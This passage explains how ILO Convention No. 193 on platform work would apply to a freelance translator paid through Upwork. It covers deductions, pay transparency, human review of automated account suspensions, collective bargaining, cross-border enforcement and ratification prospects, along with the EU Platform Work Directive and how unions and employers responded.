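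As a self-employed person, the translator would have a right to receive the $350 on time and in full, minus lawful deductions. Upwork's 10% fee would probably be allowed, since the translator knows the rate before accepting the contract. Subasinghe argues that Article 10, read with the ILO's older convention on wages, bars deductions that a platform imposes unilaterally. But the older convention concerns wages under an employment contract, so the argument is weaker for freelancers.

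South Africa might also extend its minimum wage to freelancers. That would make no difference to this translator, who at 2.37 cents a word would have to translate fewer than 64 words an hour to earn less than the 2024 minimum of about $1.51. It would help people on much lower rates, such as microtask workers, if the government counted their time properly. The convention doesn't directly address waiting time or other unpaid hours. Subasinghe thinks governments will need to consider them anyway, because the ILO's conventions on working hours treat time at an employer's disposal as work.

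Article 11 would entitle the translator to clear information about the payment and deductions. Upwork already provides much of this. A more useful national rule would make platforms show the expected hourly pay of a fixed-price job, which the convention allows but doesn't require.

The translator would gain more protection against losing the account, which matters because freelancers need their record on the site to win further work. If Upwork's software suspended the account, the translator could ask for a written explanation and a review with "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano reads this phrase as requiring a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision. Platforms would also have to tell workers in advance how automated systems affect their access to work.

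The review wouldn't cover an ordinary dispute with a client who dislikes the translation, because no automated system made that decision. It could matter a lot on Toloka, where a language model checks workers' output before the platform accepts it.

Collective bargaining may be the most promising route to higher pay, and the convention protects it for self-employed workers too. In many countries, freelancers who agree on a common price risk breaking competition law, which treats them as rival businesses. Upwork had fewer than 100 translators for several of the project's languages, so a protected right to bargain together could give them influence over the price per word.

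Enforcing any of this across borders would be hard. Under Article 19, the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern the worker's terms, "taking into account the contractual arrangements", unless national or international rules provide otherwise. A platform could argue that these arrangements include its standard terms, which might choose Californian law. De Stefano replies that the convention also guarantees easy access to fair dispute resolution, so a clause that forces someone to sue abroad over a small sum shouldn't count. That reading is sensible, but a court could read "preferably" differently.

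These provisions would place no direct duties on the research team. They require governments to regulate platforms and the intermediaries between platforms and workers, which do not include a client that sets the price per word. A team that pays too little would still answer only to its funder, its ethics board or a conference.

### When the treaty takes effect

ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that, like other ILO conventions, No. 193 binds only the countries that ratify it. ILO conventions normally come into force a year after two countries have ratified them, so this one can't take effect before June 2027. In July 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* listed no date for its entry into force. In September, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their labour minister to ratify, according to *Mauritius*,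 a report by BWI, an international federation of construction unions.

The United States and New Zealand voted against the convention. The employment law firm Littler, which advises employers, thinks the United States is unlikely to ratify it but expects dozens of other countries to do so, including some in the European Union (*ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*). For a translator, ratification by the country where they work matters more than ratification by the United States. If Nigeria ratified and the United States didn't, Nigeria would still have to protect platform workers on its territory, though it might struggle to enforce a ruling against an American company.

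### The EU directive stops at the border

The European Union's Platform Work Directive goes further than the convention in some respects. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. When the facts point to a platform controlling and directing someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close an account, while the convention requires human involvement only when the worker asks for a review.

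The directive covers work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. An annotator in Romania can therefore use it against an American platform, but an annotator in Kenya can't use it against Toloka, which is based in the Netherlands. The directive gives genuinely self-employed workers, such as a freelance translator in Romania, information and safeguards but no minimum pay.

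### How unions, employers and campaigners responded

Union federations welcomed the convention. ITF's *Historic victory for platform workers* said that platforms "shape, organise and govern" work as well as connecting people with it. IndustriALL's *Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026) called the adoption a landmark victory. In the Philippines, where many people do online data work, a labour group urged the government to ratify it and described the platforms' business model as "built on precarious work, low pay, and the denial of labor rights" (Ecaldre, *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention*, 2026).

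Human Rights Watch called the new ILO treaty a turning point for millions of workers and asked governments to ratify it quickly. It also pointed out that negotiators ran out of time to adopt the recommendation planned alongside the treaty, which would have given detailed guidance on putting it into practice.

Employers had opposed a treaty from early on. The labour law blog OnLabor reports that an ILO expert meeting in October 2022 ended without conclusions after strong employer opposition and a walkout, and that employers objected again in 2023 when the ILO decided to negotiate a standard. During the negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, employers' representatives and a few governments argued for more flexible and less prescriptive rules. The employers' and workers' spokespeople negotiated the clause on freelancers' minimum wages behind closed doors. De Stefano notes that this leaves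 little record of what they meant by it, so courts and governments will have to interpret it mainly from the text.
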